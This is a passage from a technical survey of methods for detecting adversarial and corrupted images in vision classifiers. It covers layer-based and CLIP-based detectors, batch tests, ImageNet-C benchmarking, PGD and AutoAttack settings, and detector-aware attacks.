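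### Uneven changes between layers

A small perturbation has to grow as it passes through the network to change the predicted label. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured where this growth happens by comparing each clean image with an altered copy at every layer. Some copies were attacked, and others were harmlessly cropped, mirrored or given random noise. For each step from one layer to the next, they set a limit based on the growth caused by harmless changes. On average over 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of the attacked copies exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of the harmless copies. Under attack, the step with the most growth accounted for about 70% of the total.

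A deployed detector has no clean copy for comparison, so Yun and colleagues designed two scores that need only the image itself. For the first, they trained small networks to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. These networks learn how the layers of clean images normally fit together. If e_k is the squared reconstruction error at layer k, n the number of reconstructed layers and s the softmax of the errors, the score is

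RT = (log n − H(s)) · log( (1/n) Σ_k e_k )

H is the entropy. The first factor is 0 when all the layers have the same error and approaches log n when one layer accounts for nearly all of the error. The second factor measures the average size of the errors.

The other score, LT, covers the step from the last features to the logits, which the reconstruction leaves out. It uses a few slight image transformations, which the researchers tuned to change the features of clean images while keeping their predictions stable. LT is a more elaborate version of the consistency check above, and it is high when the prediction changes a lot relative to the features.

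To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each against the scores of clean images and converts the rank to a position on a standard normal curve. It then adds the squares of the two positions. A score higher than 97.7% of clean images converts to 2, and a score lower than 97.7% of them converts to −2. Either adds 4 to the total, so unusually low scores also count as suspicious.

All of this requires clean images from the classifier's domain, but no labels, attacked images or outside models. For CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to fit the small networks and transformations, and other images to compute the ranks and set the threshold.

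On a CIFAR-10 network, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. On ImageNet it reached 0.9999 against PGD and 0.912 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. But the same paper also reports that the detector caught only 88.9% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%, and 93.9% at 50%. A detector with those rates can't have an AUROC above about 0.96, so the two AutoAttack results must come from different set-ups. The lower figures are the safer guide for choosing a threshold.

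Yun and colleagues tested their detector on corrupted images without adversarial perturbations, using a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Change to the images | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% |
| Brightness | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% |

Setting a new threshold for each kind of altered image brought every rate back to about 5%. The new thresholds for noise and pixelation are higher, which can only let more attacks through.

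The size of a change doesn't explain the false alarms by itself. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise and kept only the images whose label stayed the same. The detector flagged 4.5% of these images with noise of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a typical limit for attacks, and 17.5% at 32/255. It therefore responds to something more specific than a change in pixels, but severe corruptions can produce that too.

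### Responses of vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images without a fixed output layer. It converts images and texts into vectors in the same space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vector of one such text for each class. An attacker can perturb the image to bring it closer to the wrong text, but this may also change its similarity to many other texts.

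Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used 70 general texts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. Their detector computes an image's similarity to every text and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers. For each category, four numbers describe how strong and how spread out the similarities are. Most of the others measure whether related texts get similar values, how far the similarities are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred or its contrast changes. A small neural network turns the 43 numbers into a score.

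Unlike the other methods in this section, this one needs attacked images for training. When a separate network was trained for each attack, the AUROCs for one version of CLIP on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.986 to 0.999. A more realistic test used a network trained only on PGD images. On the same model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.978 against AutoAttack and 0.904 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the AUROC for attacks not used in training was always at least 0.90.

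Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed groups of numbers to see which mattered. The table gives the results for PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Numbers used | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 0.947 | 74.1% |
| Categories and distance from clean images | 0.953 | 76.5% |
| Categories and related texts | 0.967 | 84.0% |
| Categories and stability | 0.978 | 88.3% |
| All 43 | 0.987 | 92.9% |

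Stability under small changes helped more than any other addition, so part of the detector's success comes from the same effect that feature squeezing uses. Measuring stability also takes the most computation, because the model must process three extra copies of the image. The full detector took 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the MSP.

The MSP did well in some of these tests, reaching 0.994 against PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.982 for the new detector on the same model. This seems to contradict the finding that attacks raise confidence and push the MSP's AUROC below 0.5. A likely explanation is that Vashagh and Razavi-Far treated a high MSP as the sign of an attack, since they use the MSP itself as the detection score. That rule could detect an attack that makes CLIP unusually confident, but it would be useless for finding ordinary mistakes, which are indicated by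 a low MSP.

The paper doesn't test the detector on corrupted images and leaves real-world changes in the data to future work. This gap is significant because the network has learned only to separate clean images from attacked ones. A foggy photograph belongs to neither group, and nothing in the training determines whether the detector will flag it.

### Testing a batch of images

Tramèr's theorem about the difficulty of detecting attacks applies to single images. A company that receives a stream of images can instead check whether the latest batch as a whole looks like clean data, which is easier. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that compares a batch with a reference set of clean images in two ways.

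The first comparison measures how widely the classifier's features spread. It gives each pair of images in a set a similarity between 0 and 1, and defines the spread V as 1 minus the average similarity. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets:

VD = (V_reference − V_batch)²

If the average similarity is 0.3 in the reference set and 0.6 in the batch, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.4, and VD is 0.09.

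The second comparison tests how stable the features are under noise. USAD adds random noise to each image several times and records the variation in the features as a covariance matrix. It then measures how much these matrices differ between the batch and the reference set. USAD combines the results of the two comparisons with a formula like the one for the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to information that both results contain.

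To decide whether the combined value is unusually large, the test mixes the batch and the reference images together, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the value for each split. It flags the batch if the original value is larger than about 95% of the recalculated ones. If the batch and the reference images come from the same distribution, the test flags the batch at most 5% of the time.

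The method requires clean reference images and access to the classifier's features, but no training on attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks limited to 4/255. It flagged essentially every batch of ten attacked images, while the best earlier batch test in their comparison flagged 75%.

Real batches may contain only a few attacked images. The table gives the share of batches flagged when some of the 50 images in each were clean.

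| Clean images in the batch | USAD | Spread only | Instability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 35.6% |
| 60% | 90.0% | 99.8% | 14.2% |
| 80% | 35.0% | 77.8% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 5.6% |

USAD missed about two thirds of the batches that mixed ten attacked images with 40 clean ones. Using the spread alone worked much better, so adding the instability measure made the test worse here. Zhou and colleagues keep both because an attacker who knows about the test can hide the change in spread more easily than the instability.

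Flagging a batch does not identify which images to reject. The two measures can be split into a contribution from each image, which gives an order for checking the images, but the 5% limit on false alarms applies only to the batch. The limit also assumes that clean batches resemble the reference set, and a camera that moves from sunshine into fog breaks that assumption without any attack. The section on telling attacks from corruptions covers one such harmless shift, which Zhou and colleagues examined.

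## Testing on corrupted images

Researchers tested most of the attack detectors in the previous section only on clean and attacked photographs. The usual test set for fog, noise and blur is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019 to measure classifiers' accuracy on corrupted images. Its labels identify what each image shows but not whether a detector should flag it, so anyone who tests a detector on ImageNet-C must first decide which images it should flag.

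### Making ImageNet-C

A program applies each of 15 types of corruption, at each of five severities, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. This gives 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply one extra type per group for tuning.

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
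| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Each type of corruption imitates something that happens to real pictures. For example, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise comes from bit errors. The elastic corruption stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

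Gaussian noise is the simplest to write down. The program adds a random number to every input value and clips the result to the allowed range:

x′ = clip(x + σ·n)

Here n is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each value, and the severity sets σ. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) lists σ for the five levels as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On the usual 256-step scale, σ is about 20 steps at the mildest level and 97 at the strongest. A typical adversarial attack can change each value by at most 8 steps.

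CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10. Some papers use only the 15 main corruption types and others add the four extra ones, so two papers' CIFAR-10-C averages may cover different images.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions hide an object much more than others. To stop the hardest ones from dominating the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E_s,c is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

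CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

Suppose a classifier's error rates on fog are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities, and AlexNet's are 40, 55, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 200 and 335, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 200/335, or 59.7%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruption types. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and a classifier that does worse has an mCE above 100%.

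A classifier can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on all images. The relative version subtracts each model's error rate on clean images from every term before dividing. If the clean error rates in the example are 10% for the classifier and 35% for AlexNet, the sums become 150 and 160, and the relative corruption error is 93.8%. Fog adds almost as many mistakes for the classifier as for AlexNet, even though the classifier makes far fewer mistakes in fog overall.

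In the original results, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

Scores have improved a lot since then. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a more recent convolutional network. *DINOv3* (2025) lists an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for a simple classifier trained on a very large pretrained network's output, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. The table doesn't show whether these two figures are divided by AlexNet's errors, so they may not be on the same scale as the mCE scores. The progress is large either way, since ResNet-50's plain error rate on ImageNet-C is about 61%.

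Averaging over 15 corruption types also hides large differences in accuracy between them. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision-language model CLIP averaged 25.7% accuracy, but it correctly labelled 55.0% of images with changed brightness and 13.0% of those with Gaussian noise.

### Turning an accuracy benchmark into a detection test

The simplest conversion treats the original photographs as negatives and the corrupted copies as positives, then computes an AUROC. This measures detection of any shift. The result depends heavily on which severities the tester includes. Suppose a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8, 15, 30, 60 and 90% of the images at severities 1 to 5. Its detection rate would be 41% over all severities, 60% over the top three and 90% at the highest.

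Severity numbers are also a poor guide to how much harm a corruption does. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 72.3% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 44.4% | 19.5% |
| Defocus blur | 63.5% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 25.9% |
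| Elastic | 75.2% | 67.2% | 74.7% | 72.1% | 62.5% |

At severity 5, the classifier correctly labels more than three times as many images with the elastic corruption as with the contrast corruption. Elastic corruption is also harder for the classifier at severity 2 than at severity 4, and the same is true for the paper's own network. A rule that flags every image at severity 3 or above would therefore accept some images that are harder for the classifier than some of those it rejects.

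*SwordBench* (2026), another benchmark that uses ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often obscures the object. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it removes some of the most useful positives for testing a detector, since a system should certainly reject an unreadable image.

The table also shows that a detector that flagged every low-contrast image would discard a correct label 72.3% of the time at severity 1 and 19.5% of the time at severity 5. Failure labels avoid this problem of flagging harmless corruptions. Testing a dirty-lens warning requires any-shift labels instead, preferably with a separate result for each corruption type and severity.

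A test must also specify which corruptions the detector may see in advance. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and offer four extra types for tuning instead. But speckle noise, one of the four, is so similar to the three test noises that it hardly counts as a different corruption. When Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with speckle noise, its average accuracy on those three doubled, from about 27% to 54%, but rose only from about 42% to 45% on the other 12 types.

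The same thing could happen to a detector whose weights or threshold were tuned on speckle noise. A stricter test is to hold back a whole group of corruptions. For example, the tester could tune the detector on blur, weather and digital corruptions and test it on noise, then repeat this with each of the other groups held back. The tester should also split the data by photograph, because every photograph appears in all 75 versions. Otherwise the detector may be tuned on a clean photograph of a dog and tested on the same photograph with fog added.

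The file format can also affect test results, though this is less obvious. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise has some compression damage too. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on noisy images and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise. It labelled 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files, even though the two versions look almost the same to a person.

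A detection score may separate ImageNet-C from the original photographs partly by responding to the extra compression. Saving the clean images in the same way would remove this difference. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files store pixel values without compression.

An average score also depends on how much weight each corruption type gets. ImageNet-C gives snow the same weight as JPEG compression, which is reasonable for a general benchmark but wrong for a camera inside a warehouse. With separate results for each type, users can compute an average that fits the conditions in which they will use their own camera.

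### Detection at each severity

Mohammed and colleagues tested whether their single-pass uncertainty method, GEM-FI, could tell clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones. For each severity, they reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), averaged over 19 corruption types. Precision is the share of flagged images that are corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted images that the detector flags. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, guessing gives an AUPR of about 50%.

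Detection was weak on mild corruptions and improved with severity. Two earlier methods had an AUPR of about 55% at severity 1 and between 70% and 75% at severity 5. At severity 2, GEM-FI reached 59.4%, below plain MSP at 61.9%. The best method at that severity, which adjusts the classifier's evidence by how common similar features were in training, reached only 63.2%.

GEM-FI is much better than this at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, so a good result on novel classes is weak evidence that a method can detect corruptions. Mohammed and colleagues say they didn't design the method for corruptions. They explain that a mildly corrupted picture still contains plenty of evidence for its class, so the network stays confident.

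That confidence is a fault in a detector meant to flag any shift, but not in one meant to flag the classifier's failures, if the classifier still labels the images correctly. The AUPR doesn't show whether it does, so it would help if papers reported the classifier's accuracy at each severity next to the detection result.

### Average case and worst case

Tests on corruptions and tests on attacks measure different quantities, even when both report an "accuracy under perturbation".

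| | Average case (corruptions) | Worst case (attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | E over c from C of P( f(c(x)) = y ) | P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ) |
| What picks the change | Chance, at the frequencies in C | An attacker who knows the classifier |
| Size of the change | Often large | At most the budget ε |

In the table, f is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and C a collection of corruptions. Suppose two photographs each have 100 altered versions, and the classifier correctly labels all 100 versions of one and 99 of the other. Its average-case accuracy is 99.5%, but its worst-case accuracy is 50% because an attacker would find the one version it mislabels.

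(Hendrycks and Dietterich write the worst case slightly differently, with the minimum over δ outside the probability. Read literally, that makes the attacker use one perturbation for every image. The version in the table lets the attacker choose a new one each time, as real attacks usually do.)

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a quantity between these two, the chance that a small, natural change leaves the label the same, whether or not the label is right. To measure it, they made short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, slides or changes size. When the size changed, a ResNet-18 switched its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Labels can therefore flip quite often without an attack, which should worry anyone who uses zooming to detect attacks.

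### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby attacks

Ford and colleagues argue that the average case and the worst case are two views of the same weakness. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, for which a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. Let d be the distance from a clean image to that boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n input values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part has standard deviation σ, however large n is. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate μ in noise is

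μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A noisy copy is typically σ√n away, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 input values. The classifier gets 99% of these copies right, but an attacker who moves the image straight towards the nearest error only has to go about 1/24 as far.

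The formula also shows why small errors in noise are hard to get rid of. Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the closest errors that PGD could find on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most images fell near the predicted line. In one example, a network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why nearby errors exist than for setting a safe distance.

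For images that already contain noise, a limit holds without assuming a linear classifier. If the error rate μ in noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No training method can raise this limit except by lowering μ.

Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence against attacks should also test it on a benchmark such as ImageNet-C. One reason is that measuring accuracy on corrupted images is easy, while finding the exact worst case for a neural network is computationally intractable in general. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test could have exposed them earlier.

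Passing a test on corrupted images is much weaker evidence about a classifier's resistance to attacks than failing one. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence attackers had already defeated, still made labels flip 41% less often under natural changes to small ImageNet pictures. Failing isn't conclusive either. Ford and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained on attacked images resisted small attacks but was only 78.2% accurate in noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one.

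### Adversarial training and fog

Rusak and colleagues tested the link on ImageNet, where Ford and colleagues had found no suitable adversarially trained classifier to study. The table combines results from both papers, with each accuracy averaged over five severity levels.

| Classifier | Training | All corruptions | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 76.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 74.0% |
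| | Adversarial | 80.9% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 39.2% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| | Adversarial | 29.1% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 45.0% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| | Adversarial | 35.0% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 54.1% |

Adversarial training raised the overall average on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by ten points on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks does not imply robustness to corruptions.

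The overall drop on ImageNet somewhat overstates the damage, because adversarial training also makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly labelled 60.5% of clean images, while the ordinary one correctly labelled 75.2%. This gap of nearly 15 points is larger than the 10-point gap on ImageNet-C.

The loss of clean accuracy can't explain the results on fog and contrast, though, where the ResNet-50 lost 40 and 31 points. Although the two papers' average results conflict, Ford and colleagues report the same weakness to these two corruptions on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

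The argument from noise gives no reason to expect an improvement on fog, because it concerns independent random changes to each pixel, whereas fog is smooth and covers the whole image. A plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in brightness. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences that outline the object, so the network may ignore those as well.

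Training on noise helps a little against attacks. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 18.1% to 28.1%. But the attack could change each pixel value by only a quarter of one brightness step, and the adversarially trained network reached 58.5%.

More recent evidence from other vision tasks also suggests a loose connection. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 76 models for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image. Robustness to attacks correlated positively but not strongly with robustness to corruptions, and only when the benchmark limited the overall size of the perturbation. Under the common limit of 8/255 per pixel, almost every model failed completely, so the scores varied too little to show a correlation.

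For detectors, it is safest to assume that neither test can replace the other. Ford and colleagues' argument is about the classifier's errors, so it doesn't show whether a detector score that rises under attack will also rise on foggy images or stay low. The layer-comparison detector from the previous section, for example, detected attacks well but also raised false alarms on most pixelated images.

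Adversarially training the classifier also changes which images a failure detector has to flag. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 mislabels about 95% of fogged images, so the detector would have to flag nearly all of them. Someone who chose that classifier based only on attack tests would not know this.

### Newer sets and the limits of synthetic damage

ImageNet-C adds one corruption at a time to photographs that were mostly sharp and well lit. But a picture taken at night is dark, noisy and blurred at once, and the camera's software may have smoothed away some of the noise. ImageNet-C's simulated fog also obscures near and distant objects equally, unlike real fog.

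ImageNet-3DCC, a set of "3D common corruptions", deals with that last problem by using the depth of the scene. SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH includes eight of its types: fog, near focus, far focus, two kinds of motion blur, low light, camera sensor noise and fewer colours. ImageNet-C-bar instead uses synthetic corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C.

Yang, Shi and colleagues report mCE values for all three sets. Their method, Suppress and Diversify, is added to training and favours the parts of a network whose responses change least under corruption. AugMix trains on blends of altered copies of each image.

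| Classifier or training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

The classifiers rank in roughly the same order on all three sets, so ImageNet-C is still useful for telling a much better classifier from a worse one. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, adding Suppress and Diversify to AugMix lowered the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it slightly on ImageNet-C-bar. A detector tuned and tested on similar corruptions could also show a gain that doesn't carry over to other corruptions, and testing it on a second set is an easy way to check.

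It is less clear how well these results carry over to real weather. SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH concludes that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real-world shifts, but it studied the accuracy of segmentation models. A proxy that ranks models correctly may still give the wrong false-alarm rate for a detector. Setting a threshold reliably for a particular camera requires some degraded images from that camera.

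Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the web images used to train many recent models already include plenty of blur, noise and compression. They searched LAION, a collection of such images, and easily found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had plateaued, and it was no longer clear whether models had learned to cope with unfamiliar corruptions or had seen similar ones in training.

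LAION-C, a replacement for ImageNet-C, uses six rare distortions. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. In the features of a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Nineteen people also viewed the images in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

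LAION-C is a good test of whether a detector can flag truly unfamiliar images, but cameras hardly ever produce mosaics like the ones it contains. ImageNet-C has the opposite weakness for models trained on web images, because their training data may already include similar corruptions. If the training set contained thousands of foggy photographs, a detector of unfamiliar inputs may be right to accept a photograph of a dog in fog. The classifier can still mislabel the dog, so labels that record whether the classifier failed remain meaningful regardless of its training data.

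## Testing on attacked images

ImageNet-C gives every tester the same corrupted photographs, but there is no such standard set of attacked images, because an attacker computes each perturbation for a particular classifier, and perhaps for a particular detector as well. Testers therefore have to run the attacks themselves, and a weak attack makes even a poor detector look good. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, point out that papers on OOD detectors mostly neglect attacks, and that those that include them use such different settings that the results are hard to judge.

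Detection results on attacked images depend most on what the attacker knows, how much the attack may change the image, how many steps it may take, and whether the results include failed attacks.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Most tests assume a white-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's answers, which makes the test easier to pass. Even a white-box attacker may not know that a detector exists.

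The one-step attack from the first section is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the full budget ε in its single step. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 87% of the attacked images, assigning an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same kind of step many times, with a smaller step size α, and recomputes the directions after each one:

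x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y)) )

If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the clip operation moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. It also keeps all values within the valid brightness range. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the 256-step scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The random start might put the value at 103. Three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 108, because clipping reduces 109 to 108. The other pixels have also changed, so if lowering this one now increases the loss, the next step takes it to 106. FGSM would have moved it from 100 to 108 in a single step.

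AutoAttack is a standard collection of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. The PGD variants adjust their step size automatically, so testers have fewer settings to get wrong. Lorenz and colleagues consider it unsettled whether AutoAttack is stronger than PGD. More importantly for detectors, standard AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so catching its images does not show that a detector can withstand attacks designed to evade it.

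### Why random noise is no substitute

An attack at 8/255 changes each value by at most 8 steps out of 256, and random noise can do the same. The effects are very different, as the linear model from the first section shows. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it has d = 150,528 inputs, and here they all get the same weight w. An attacker who wants to raise the score raises every value by ε, which changes the score by

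ε·w·d

Random-sign noise raises or lowers each value by ε on the toss of a coin. The changes average zero. Since the variances of independent changes add up, the standard deviation of the total is

ε·w·√d

The ratio of the first expression to the second is √d, or about 388. The chosen perturbation therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as the typical random one, even though both change every value by the same amount.

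With ε at 0.007 and w at 0.01, as in the first section, the attack moves the score by 10.5, while the noise typically moves it by 0.027. For noise to move the score by 10.5, each value would have to change by about 2.7, which is more than the whole brightness range of 1. Trying many random perturbations doesn't help either, because the attack's effect on the score is 388 standard deviations from the average.

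The ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is largest when the weights are equal. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 310 for an image of this size.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a more general version in *Robustness of classifiers*. They compared the smallest perturbation that changes a label with the smallest one that does so in a random direction. For a linear classifier with d inputs, the random perturbation must be about √d times as large, with high probability. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is nearly flat. The older paper *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial change.

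The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues also covers an attacker with limited control. If the attacker can choose freely only within a random set of m directions, the factor falls to √(d/m). With control of 1% of the directions, the factor is 10 for any image size, so even a limited attack can be far more effective than noise.

Real networks don't follow the linear calculation exactly. If they did, a clean image and its FGSM copy would lie in a region where the network behaves as one linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network bends significantly more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The objection applies less to the result by Fawzi and colleagues, which needs only a nearly flat boundary. The bending is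 also a good reason to use PGD, which recomputes its direction at each step.

Training on random noise also did little to protect one digit classifier from attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained it on images in which every pixel was randomly raised or lowered by ε. FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of images, compared with 89.4% without such training.

### Budgets, steps and failed attacks

A budget specifies both a number and a way of measuring the size of a change. The limit of 8/255 applies to each value separately, so it is an L∞ budget. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, while the same change to every value of a 224 by 224 image gives 12.2. An L2 budget of 3 is therefore generous for the CIFAR-10 image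 but tight for the larger one.

A budget can also be too large for the test to be meaningful. Tramèr describes a detector of attacks on handwritten digits whose inventors reported good results at an L2 budget of 8.9. That is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with this budget could replace a 3 with a genuine image of an 8, which no detector should flag.

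The number of steps limits how thoroughly the attack searches. A detector that catches images attacked with 10 steps may miss those attacked with 100, so a tester should keep adding steps until the result stops changing. Comparing attacks is also useful, because if a one-step attack fools the detector more often than a 100-step attack with the same budget, something is probably wrong with the longer one.

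The last setting is easy to overlook. Suppose a tester attacks 100 photographs and the classifier mislabels 60 of them. The detector flags 55 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40.

| What the test counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacked images flagged | 60 of 100 |
| Successful attacks flagged | 55 of 60, or 92% |
| Attacks that got a wrong label accepted | 5 of 100 |

The 60% is the right figure for a detector that should flag every attempted attack. The 92% is more relevant if the detector should flag classification errors, since the classifier still labels the 40 harmless images correctly. The 5% measures the actual danger, because it covers the classifier and the detector together. The test should also start from images that the classifier labels correctly, or it will count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

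### An attacker who knows about the detector

The detectors in the earlier section on adversarial examples did well against attackers who didn't know about them. That isn't enough for a system that people have a reason to deceive. Someone whose images keep getting rejected will guess that there is a detector, and many detectors come from published papers with public code.

A detector-aware attack searches for one perturbation that both fools the classifier and keeps the detection score normal. Since these goals share a perturbation budget, pursuing one may reduce success at the other. The size of the reduction depends on the detector and on how well the attack balances the two goals.

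Kalita and Singh tested their detector on four CIFAR-10 networks. It checks whether an image's label stays the same under six mild changes, such as blur and rotation, and the attacker tried to keep the wrong label stable under them too. They varied how much weight the attacker gave to this stability, with 0 meaning that the attacker ignored the detector.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, attacked against clean | AUROC, wrong against right labels on attacked images |
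|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

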